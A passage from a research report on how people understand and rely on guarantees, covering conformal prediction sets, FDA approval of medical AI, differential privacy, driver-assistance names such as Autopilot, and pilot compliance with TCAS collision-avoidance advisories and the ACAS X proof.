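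Although the distorted images violated an assumption behind the guarantee, participants rarely saw a set that missed the right label. Across all the images with the kinds of distortion that the researchers used, coverage fell to between 72% and 91%. But participants saw a smaller selection, in which the sets contained the right label for all the easy images and 90% of the hard ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would notice if coverage fell sharply.

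Researchers can also break a guarantee's conditions themselves. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reported that prediction sets improved performance compared with a single prediction in experiments with 120 people. Cresswell and colleagues object that the team invalidated the guarantee by choosing the test images by hand to highlight particular cases.

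Neither of the two large experiments asked participants what they thought the percentage meant. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether people misinterpret coverage the way they misinterpret conventional confidence intervals. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still lack a deep understanding of prediction sets as an aid to human decisions. An easy, direct test would be to show doctors the coverage for each group in the table above and a list for a patient from the smaller group, then ask how likely it is that her diagnosis is on the list. A doctor who answers 90% has applied the average to an individual case.

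### The expectation gap

Auditors have long used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an assurance covers and what its readers think it covers. An auditor's report gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, but investors may also take it to mean that the company is sound or that nobody in it has committed fraud.

In the late 1990s, accountants began offering a seal called WebTrust to online shops that met criteria for business practices, handling of transactions and protection of customers' information. Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust Assurances*, found that consumers also took the seal as an assurance about the quality of the goods, which it did not cover.

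People can also underestimate what a seal assures. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why so skeptical?*, ran an online experiment with 757 people and found that those who were sceptical of a web seal mistrusted the site's provider more and felt less protected. Some scepticism is reasonable. US regulators fined TRUSTe, which awards privacy seals, $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites display its seal without adequately checking them. But people who doubt that an issuer did its checks may still not know what the checks cover. A shopper could distrust the WebTrust seal and still wrongly think it was about the quality of the goods.

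Drug approval is a more familiar guarantee, and many people overestimate what it covers. In *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) surveyed 2,944 US adults and found that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. But the agency weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, so it can approve a drug that helps only a little or one that has serious side effects.

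Differential privacy is closer to a formal proof, because it is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's data. Including or excluding that person's data can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε is a number that the developer chooses. A company can truthfully call its system differentially private whether ε is 0.1 or 10. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals very little about the person. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the guarantee is almost worthless.

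The protection also depends on where the system adds random noise to hide individual answers. If a person's phone adds the noise, the company never receives her true answer. If the company adds it only when publishing statistics, its staff can still see her true answer, and so can a hacker who breaks into its database.

In *"I Need a Better Description"* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people about differential privacy. Participants cared about the kinds of leak that it can prevent, and were more willing to share data when such leaks were less likely. But the descriptions of differential privacy in actual use set their expectations haphazardly, so people could expect protection that a particular system did not provide. This mistake can do lasting harm, because users can't take back their data once someone has seen it.

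### Stating the limits

Short explanations can change what people choose. Schwartz and Woloshin randomly assigned participants to different explanations and asked them to choose between two drugs for high cholesterol, one shown only to lower cholesterol and the other shown to reduce heart attacks. Without an explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71% of those who read a brief warning about drugs approved on evidence such as a cholesterol reading. The share who chose an older heartburn drug over a newly approved one also rose, from 34% to 53%, when people read that the safety record of new drugs is less certain.

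Other participants also received explicit advice about which kind of drug to ask for, but this made no further difference. Stating the limit when people had to choose was apparently enough. However, the choices were hypothetical, and each explanation described a limit that distinguished the two options, whereas a pilot reading about the limits of her only collision-avoidance system has no alternative product to choose.

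People can also respond to the strength of a mathematical guarantee when it is explained in a form they can use. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of explaining ε to 963 people. Explanations that gave the odds of a leak worked better than examples of the system's output or standard descriptions that left ε out. People were also less willing to share their data when the protection was weaker. This counts against the idea that people assume every proof gives complete protection, at least when they can see how much it leaves out.

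It is harder to show that warnings improve trust in an AI system. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each included a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and an image highlighting the areas that influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

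Before the task, some participants saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the system's prediction for the same lesion. No group received a certificate or proof. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between participants' ratings and the system's actual performance, which they calculated in six ways.

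Participants saw the warning once, before they started. It had no reliable effect on a general questionnaire about trust. In ratings of individual cases, the group that received it differed significantly from the group that saw no examples in three of six analyses of trust and four of six analyses of estimated accuracy. The warning was the only manipulation with a fairly consistent effect on calibration.

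The warning also may not have caused the difference, because the group that received it had seen examples as well. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw the same two examples without the warning, and that difference was not significant. The warning did not make people more cautious either. Average trust in the predictions was 73 out of 100 in the group that received it and 67 in the group that saw no examples. Perhaps people took the disclosure as a sign of honesty, which would be consistent with signalling theory.

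Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. It varied much more with the set of cases they saw than with what they had read beforehand, and Ventura and colleagues conclude that people picked up on differences in the quality of the predictions. But part of this variation may come from how the study measured calibration. If everyone gives a trust rating of 70 whatever they see, people whose system was right 70% of the time look perfectly calibrated, while people whose system was right 90% of the time look 20 points off. The sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust but only 6% of the variation in trust itself, so people probably adjusted their trust less than the 31% figure suggests.

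A developer can also change the guarantee to fit what people are likely to think it means. If doctors assume that 90% coverage applies to each group of patients, the developer can calculate a separate threshold for each group. Bellotti and Zhao tried this on income data and images of skin lesions. With a single threshold, coverage was close to the target overall but far too low in some small groups. Using separate thresholds brought it close to the target in all the groups they examined.

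This works only for groups that the developer has defined in advance, and it usually makes the lists longer. Very small groups are a particular problem. If a group has only eight past patients, a new patient's score can fall in any of nine positions relative to theirs. Even a threshold set at the highest of the eight scores covers only eight of those positions, or 89%. To guarantee 90% for that group, the program would have to list every possible diagnosis, which would be no use to the doctor.

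## Surveys and choice experiments with patients, clinicians, drivers and passengers

Patients may care a great deal about FDA approval even if they misunderstand what it covers. Asking them directly how much it matters is a poor way to find out, because people who consider one assurance at a time tend to want all of them. For example, most of Scharowski and colleagues' participants said they preferred labelled AI, but the label raised their trust only modestly. In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, so the approved system may also be the less accurate one.

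### Choosing between two visits

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a clinic, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI system would give an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits.

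Because of this randomisation, visits with FDA-approved AI were on average the same as visits with unapproved AI in other respects, including accuracy, so if people chose them more often, approval must have been the reason. People chose visits with approved AI 11.1 percentage points more often. Since they always chose one visit from each pair, this works out at about 55.5% of the visits with approved AI and 44.5% of the others. In about half the pairs, both visits had the same approval status, so approval could not affect the choice. When only one of the two had approved AI, people chose it about 61% of the time.

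| Feature | Compared with | Effect on choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
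| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No such certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No such certification | 7.8 |

Trust ratings followed a similar pattern. Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, and that performance above specialist level was nearly three times as important as FDA approval. But that ratio is measured from a baseline of an AI system worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly offer. Moving from general practitioner level to specialist level added 5.7 points, about half as much as approval did.

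If the effects are additive, about 55% of people would choose an approved system that matches a general practitioner over an unapproved one that matches a specialist. The experiment measured averages, so it can't confirm this for any particular combination. Choosing the approved system wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because respondents read how well the AI performed but not who had measured it, and approval may have given them a reason to believe the claim. They would be counting the same evidence twice only if they knew that the performance figure came from the regulator's own review.

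Telling respondents about the system's limits had surprisingly little effect. They were no less likely to choose visits that used AI trained on data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people than visits with no information about the data. Disclosing this weakness would therefore have neither hurt nor helped a developer, compared with not mentioning it. Respondents may have assumed the worst when they were told nothing about the data. Most were also white, and may have thought that the limit didn't affect them.

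### Why choosing a system is not relying on it

University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* quotes Bracic as saying that the method captures patients' choices, "rather than just what they say is important in the abstract". That is an advantage over asking people to rate each feature, but the choices were hypothetical and nobody received a diagnosis. Reliance would begin after a diagnosis, when a patient told they have dry skin either buys a moisturiser or asks a doctor to look again. Someone could sensibly choose the approved system and then rely on it too much by ignoring a rash that keeps spreading.

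Every visit also involved AI, so respondents could not refuse it. They could compare approval, accuracy and training data in a table, which Bracic and colleagues acknowledge patients rarely get. A real patient may learn only that the system is approved. She might then use approval to judge its accuracy, and give approval more weight than respondents did. Respondents were always told the accuracy, so the experiment couldn't test this.

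Respondents may also have taken "approved" to mean more than it does to the FDA. Many Americans overestimate what drug approval requires, as the previous section described, and most people probably don't know that a device can reach the market because it is substantially equivalent to an older one. A choice experiment measures how much people value approval as they understand it, so if they think it means the diagnosis is almost always right, their choices reflect the value they place on a stronger guarantee than approval provides.

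### When approval counted as much as performance

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a larger role for approval. In this experiment, 340 US volunteers imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch and app that use AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

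| Information on the label | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, compared with no mention | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High performance, compared with low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by a health care provider, compared with no mention | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value over usual care, compared with no mention | 14.1 | 15.6 |
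| Endorsement by experts, compared with no mention | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External validation, compared with internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits, compared with reactive ones | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The two experiments' results on approval differ less than they seem to. Approval changed willingness to use the watch by 13.3 points, and FDA approval changed the choice of a visit by 11.1 points, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The results differ mainly in the effect of performance, which changed choices by up to 32.5 points for the rash but only 14.9 for the watch. The rash experiment covered performance from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist, whereas the watch labels had only a high and a low figure. A wider gap in performance should affect choices more, so neither experiment shows how important performance is in general.

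The volunteers were also unusually well educated. About 78% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 38% of Bracic and colleagues' respondents. Approval raised trust by 25.1 points among people better at reading health information and by 13.6 points among those worse at it. It raised willingness to use the watch by 19.9 points in the first group and 5.8 points in the second.

This doesn't fit the idea that approval is mainly a shortcut for people who cannot follow the details. High performance also had more effect on the better readers, so they may have taken in more of the label. But careful reading did not lead them to give approval less weight. They may have had good reason to value it, or they may have understood the label without knowing what a regulator checks.

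External validation added less than four points to either measure. It means that the developers tested the AI on patients from outside the group they used to build it. This is evidence that the AI works for other people too, and it would have helped patients judge where the device works. The researchers suggest that such procedures are too abstract for patients to connect with their own care. Patients who respond to the word "approved" but not to the evidence about who the device works for are likely to assume that the approval covers cases it doesn't.

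### Fewer second opinions

In a second experiment, the same volunteers each rated four labels one at a time. Some answers come closer to measuring reliance because they show whether people said they would check the result. Mentioning regulatory approval multiplied the odds of agreeing more strongly with "I would seek a second opinion" by 0.63, which would lower a 50% chance of agreeing to about 39%. High performance had no significant effect on this answer. Approval also reduced doubts about the device and increased people's stated intention to use it.

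A second opinion is a check like the one in the worked example. Whether a patient should skip it depends on how many failures approval rules out, information that wasn't on the label. Oversight by a health care provider also reduced the wish for a second opinion, but that is easier to explain, because a provider had already reviewed the result.

Approval also roughly doubled the odds of stronger agreement that the label gave people all the information they needed, its largest effect on any item. As with the robo-adviser's proof, feeling well informed may discourage people from checking the guarantee's limits. The FDA funded the research but had no role in its design or conclusions.

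Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, showed patients prototype labels that included an accuracy figure. Several found the figure high enough to trust, and one said she probably wouldn't trust anything less than 75% accurate. Others wanted to know what would happen if the device missed an illness or raised a false alarm. Asking about the consequences of errors is a better guide to reliance than setting an accuracy threshold, because a device that is 75% accurate could be useful for one decision and dangerous for another.

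### What clinicians ask for

Doctors may respond more to technical evidence than patients do. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 420 US family doctors and internists respond to such evidence. Each read about a 33-year-old woman and a fictional AI tool called MedAssist, which helped the doctor decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant or refer her for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Half the descriptions of the tool had five sentences and half had ten. The longer ones added where the developers had built and trained the tool, what data they had used, and its AUC, a measure of how well a tool distinguishes patients who have a condition from those who don't.

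The extra information had no significant effect on how confident the doctors were or how effective they thought the tool was. Their confidence in their own decision rose by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but the increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Kim and colleagues suggest that overburdened doctors have little attention to spare for more text.

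The result does not show that doctors ignore evidence about performance, because everyone who received the longer description saw the same AUC. Some doctors may have found it impressive and others disappointing, so their responses could have cancelled out. Doctors who had already assumed a similar figure would have had no reason to change their minds. To test whether doctors use the evidence, researchers would have to show some of them a good figure and others a poor one. They could vary a certificate in the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not do.

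Doctors considering a prescription trusted the tool slightly less than those considering a referral, and said they relied more on their own examination. This is a sensible response to higher stakes, though the differences were only about 0.2 points on five-point scales. The doctors answered between May 2023 and January 2024, when 81% of them had never used AI in their practice, so doctors surveyed later may respond differently. Only about 4% of the 10,000 doctors in the original sample took part.

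When clinicians say in their own words what would earn their trust, they ask for evidence of performance. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (*Is accuracy enough?*, 2026) surveyed 64 staff and 129 patients of Norwegian clinics that test nerves, muscles and brain activity. Both groups often mentioned documented clinical performance, representative training data and agreement with the clinician's judgement. Some staff said that a bad experience with one AI system had reduced their trust in others. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, a review, lists evidence of accuracy among the things that help clinicians trust AI, along with endorsement by experts and government regulators.

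In Norway, 52% of staff and 56% of patients said they would trust an AI system more if it came from Norway. Training on Norwegian data mattered to 61% of staff and 47% of patients. The data are the better reason for trust, because a system is more likely to work for patients similar to those it was trained on, while the developer's nationality is a poor guide to accuracy. Staff seemed to give the data more weight than patients did, but the difference could be due to chance.

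Patients also worried that staff would rely too much on the AI's answers (65% in the Norwegian survey). Bracic and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, valued the presence of a clinician more than any certificate. They may have overestimated what a clinician adds, since the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. A promise that a doctor checks every result is also a kind of guarantee, and patients can think it covers more than it does.

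### Whom people accept as a certifier

OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups preferred independent organisations as certifiers. Government agencies also had strong support, partly because lay users associated them with consumer protection. Only one lay user supported certification by private companies, and experts worried that companies would have a conflict of interest. In Scharowski and colleagues' larger survey, participants also showed very little support for companies, but they chose government more often than non-governmental organisations.

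The choice experiment with the rash suggests that a respected name can influence people as much as legal authority. Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, had exactly the same effect as FDA approval. Bracic and colleagues used the clinic to represent proposed national laboratories that would test medical AI, but did not tell respondents how it would assess the system. Respondents probably trusted the clinic's judgement of software because they trusted its medical care.

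Certification by the local hospital had the smallest effect, although it could be the most relevant to the patient. The FDA can establish that a system meets a basic standard, but only a local test shows whether it works with that hospital's cameras, staff and patients. People may have thought that a small hospital lacks the expertise to judge AI. If so, a national laboratory that helped hospitals run their own tests might give patients a name they trust, along with evidence of whether the system works where they are treated.

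Experts also wanted a certified system to be checked again after each update, while lay users preferred an annual check. If a developer updated a system every month, annual checks would leave users relying on most versions under a certificate for an older one. Lay users were also more positive about certification in general, whereas experts wanted to know how rigorous the process was before they trusted the result. These findings come from 30 interviews, so they only indicate how the wider groups might differ.

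### Car names as implied guarantees

A driver can form a belief about what a car will do without reading a certificate. For example, a buyer may treat a name such as "Autopilot" or "Full Self-Driving" as a promise. These names are not guarantees in the strict sense, because they state no property or conditions, so the buyer must decide for herself what is promised.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, tested what drivers infer from the name of a driving automation system alone. More than 2,000 drivers each answered questions about two of five systems, chosen at random. All five could steer and control speed but needed the driver to pay attention throughout. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands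 off the wheel. The figures for the other names ranged from 21% for Traffic Jam Assist to 33% for ProPilot Assist. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the name changes what drivers expect. The researchers did not mention car makers, but many people could have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's, so the result may reflect the company's reputation as well as the name itself.

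A name can also lead people to underestimate a system. Only 27% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Cadillac's Super Cruise, although it was the only one of the five systems that used a camera to watch the driver's eyes instead of requiring hands on the wheel. More respondents thought hands-free driving was safe with at least one system that required hands on the wheel, so the names can't help drivers tell which systems are hands-free.

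People who use the systems regularly can judge them by experience as well as by name. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 owners who routinely used Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, although none of the systems was designed for that.

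| System | Drivers who judged hands-off driving safe from the name alone | Regular users comfortable treating it as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |

The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the percentages in each row aren't directly comparable, but the three systems rank differently in the two surveys. Super Cruise's name suggested the least automation in the first survey, yet its users were the most willing to treat it as self-driving in the second. Their experience of driving hands-free, and advertisements that showed drivers clapping along to a song, probably influenced them more than the name did. IIHS suggests that the word "Assist" helped keep the ProPILOT figure low, but a third of drivers in the first survey still thought they could let go of the wheel when using ProPILOT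 Assist.

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, the journal version of the survey of owners, warn that the three groups of owners differ in more than the system they use. Most Super Cruise owners were men over 50, for instance, while Autopilot owners tended to be younger, so some of the differences in their answers would have appeared even if every car had the same system. Users of all three systems said they were more likely to eat, text or do something else while the automation was on. These self-reports are better evidence of reliance than opinions about a system's name, but weaker evidence than recordings from inside the car.

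Drivers who know that their system has limits must still notice when it reaches them. In another IIHS study, 80 people watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes and explained what the dashboard symbols meant. Most struggled to understand what was happening when the car ahead was too far away for the system to detect. Without training, most also failed to identify when the steering assistance had become inactive. A short introduction to the symbols helped many people notice this, but often they still couldn't explain why it had happened.

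### The law on names

California has treated Tesla's feature names as false advertising. An administrative law judge found that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in the state for 30 days. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before suspending its dealer licence for 30 days.

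Tesla complied. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that the driver must supervise. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla was also moving away from the "Full Self-Driving" name in Europe to help win approval there.

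Customers have found it harder to sue as a group. On 16 October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla buyers in California bring class actions over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not decide that the statement was true. The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

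The court's reasoning shows how a name differs in practice from other claims. Every owner knows what the system is called, but owners may have read quite different things about what it does. IIHS could show that a name changes expectations because it controlled what each driver saw, whereas a court has to establish what thousands of buyers read, years after they bought their cars.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve particular words and symbols for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. It also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself.

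If only officially authorised vehicles could be called "self-driving", the term would be closer to a real guarantee. Drivers could still read it too broadly, because authorisation can be limited to particular roads or conditions that the term doesn't specify. The rule would prevent them from thinking that an unauthorised car is self-driving, but they would need other information to know where an authorised one can drive itself. The survey of Super Cruise owners also suggests that changing a name may achieve little if advertisements and the experience of driving hands-free give people the same impression.

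### Flying on a recertified aircraft

Passengers have less control than drivers, and their main decision is whether to board. The FAA recertified the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, after two fatal crashes had grounded it for 20 months. In polls before its return, many people said they would be reluctant to fly on it.

Ticket sales are a poor check on those answers. The 737 MAX returned to service during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people had other reasons not to fly. Passengers also usually choose a flight by price, time and destination, often without noticing the aircraft type, and the airline can substitute a different aircraft after they book. A full flight could therefore include people who trust the recertification, people who distrust it but wanted the cheapest ticket, and people who don't know they are on a 737 MAX.

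In a choice experiment, researchers could offer people pairs of flights that differ at random in price, departure time and aircraft, and tell only some of them that regulators had recertified the 737 MAX. The discount people demand for flying on it would measure their distrust, and the difference in that discount between the two groups would measure how much of the distrust the recertification removed. An airline could run a similar test on paying passengers by offering those already booked on a 737 MAX a free change to another flight and recording how many accept.

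## Records of how pilots respond to certified safety systems

Pilots use certified safety systems for years, and radar records what they do when a system issues an instruction. This data shows reliance directly, whereas most surveys record opinions. It can't show how much certification adds to that reliance, because nobody has randomly assigned pilots to certified and uncertified systems.

### What a resolution advisory asks of a crew

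TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates how soon each will come closest. If that time is short, it issues a traffic alert, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

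IATA, the airlines' trade association, says in its guidance *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* that the crew must disconnect the autopilot and follow the advisory promptly, even if an air traffic controller has given a different instruction. If they are about to land and the advisory is to climb, they should abandon the landing. TCAS times its advisories for a pilot who starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates vertically at 0.25 g.

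On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. TCAS had advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend, but a controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend and they obeyed him. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* calls this a failure of TCAS. It was also a failure of reliance, since the two advisories were compatible and only one crew followed theirs. Instructions at the time did not consistently specify whether pilots should follow the controller or the advisory. They now put the advisory first, and the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states that pilots must obey it immediately.

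Pilots have still made this mistake under the clearer rule. *TCAS RA Survey* describes an incident over Switzerland in June 2011 in which the crew of a business jet followed a controller's clearance to descend during an advisory to climb. The jet passed an airliner at a distance of 0.6 nautical miles horizontally and 50 feet vertically. Both pilots were managers at their company, whose procedures required them to follow the advisory.

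The designers also changed TCAS to suit how pilots behave. According to an evaluation by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, version 7.1 improved the logic for reversing an advisory, which matters when one pilot ignores theirs. It also replaced the advisory "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust", to which some pilots responded in the wrong direction, with a plainer instruction to level off.

### How often crews comply

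The fullest European figures come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. The study used 12 months of radar data from busy airspace, covering over nine million flight hours. Aircraft received 1,256 first advisories, about one per 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years, so few pilots get much practice outside a simulator.

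Michalski and Drozdowski scored the responses in two ways. Method A asks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Method B allows for the five-second delay and the expected acceleration, and asks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as it could have in the time. Eight seconds after the advisory, the results were:

| Response | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
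| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Counted as too weak | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, repeated the figure that 34% of aircraft had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Timing explains most of this. The typical aircraft with an advisory to level off was climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute. Suppose a pilot climbing at that speed waits five seconds and then slows the climb at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Eight seconds after the advisory, she is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A does not count this as following the advisory, even though it is the response the designers assumed.

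Under Method B, which is fairer, full compliance was still only 55%. Crews complied much more often with advisories to level off (62–69%) than with advisories to climb (30%) or descend (34%). Nearly a quarter of crews told to climb or descend had not measurably responded after eight seconds.

*Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, by Londner and Moss, analyses radar recordings of 80,955 encounters in the United States in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Londner and Moss counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although these advisories call for 1,500. By this lenient standard, pilots complied with 44% of advisories to climb and 77% of advisories to descend, or 56% overall.

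Some of the pilots counted as complying may have done nothing. When an aircraft approaching one of two parallel runways was already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute and received an advisory to descend, the estimated compliance rate was 99.98%. Such an aircraft counts as complying if it just continues its approach. Schemmer and colleagues found the same problem with counting every agreement with correct advice as reliance. When an aircraft in that position was advised to climb, which meant giving up the landing, the estimated compliance rate was 4%.

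Even in a simulator, the measured compliance rate depends on how compliance is defined. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, put airline pilots in busy simulated traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgement. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied throughout in only 68% of the runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

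### Why crews don't follow an advisory

Pilots report much less non-compliance than appears in the radar data. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries, they reported not following about 11% of advisories. That is close to the share of responses that were absent or in the opposite direction under Michalski and Drozdowski's Method B, which was about 10%. A pilot who climbed too slowly may well remember having followed the advisory. If so, pilots report outright refusals fairly accurately but don't notice their weak responses, which are three times as common.

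Pilots most often said that they had the other aircraft in sight or were already avoiding it (45%). In another 15% of cases the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. The survey's analysts judged that about 38% of the cases might have been legitimate, but they did not accept seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason. US rules, however, let crews decline an advisory if they can definitely see the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear, so some of the non-compliance in the American data broke no rule.

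A crew that relies on sight instead of following an advisory can also reduce the other crew's protection. In November 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 kept descending despite an advisory to climb. Its pilots reported that they could see the other aircraft, a Thomas Cook 757, throughout. The Thomas Cook crew had correctly followed their advisory to descend, and then received a new one to climb.

Seeing the other aircraft can't fully explain why crews comply poorly. It should matter most at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, but Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude. Above 29,000 feet, only 14% of crews who received an advisory to climb followed it correctly by the strict Method A.

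Crews also receive many advisories they don't need. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude, a standard distance between certain kinds of traffic. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, report that some aviation organisations want TCAS to issue fewer such advisories.

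It would be reassuring if pilots ignored advisories only in harmless encounters, because the number of collisions depends on which advisories they ignore as well as how many. Suppose that 50 out of 100 encounters will end in a collision unless the pilot obeys the advisory, and the other 50 are harmless. If pilots obey 60% of advisories in both groups, there are 20 collisions. If they obey 40% in the dangerous encounters and 80% in the harmless ones, they still obey 60% overall, but there are 30 collisions.

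Londner and Moss tested this with nearly four million simulated encounters. They compared a model in which every pilot had the same chance of responding with one in which the chance depended on the encounter, as it does in the radar data. The first model underestimated the risk of collision, so pilots' selectivity appears to increase that risk. But the simulated pilots could avoid each other only through TCAS, so the simulations left out crews who saw the danger and steered clear on their own.

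In some aircraft, TCAS could not have issued a resolution advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski found that, over 14 days, 1.4% of airline flights had no working TCAS and another 0.6% spent at least five minutes in a mode that gives only traffic alerts. They believe most crews in the second group had selected the wrong mode. Other aircraft still appear on the display in that mode, so a crew could easily think it had the full protection of a certified system.

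### A proof with the pilot inside it

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, comes with the proof described at the start of this report. Prebet and Platzer give the theorem in this form:

(*init* ∧ *L*) → [((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)\*] *nocol*

*L* is the condition that the current advisory is safe from the aircraft's present position and speed. The part in square brackets is a loop. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies *L* or keeps the old one (*skip*). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and both aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that *nocol*, the absence of a collision, holds however the rounds turn out. An encounter that starts in a safe position therefore stays free of collisions.

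Jeannin and colleagues found millions of table entries whose advisories fail the test when another advisory would pass. Developers can correct these entries, but they can't correct pilots in the same way, and the theorem covers only flights in which the pilot complies. The proof assumes the same initial pilot response as TCAS does. If the system then strengthens the advisory, the pilot must respond within three seconds and accelerate at no less than a third of gravitational acceleration.

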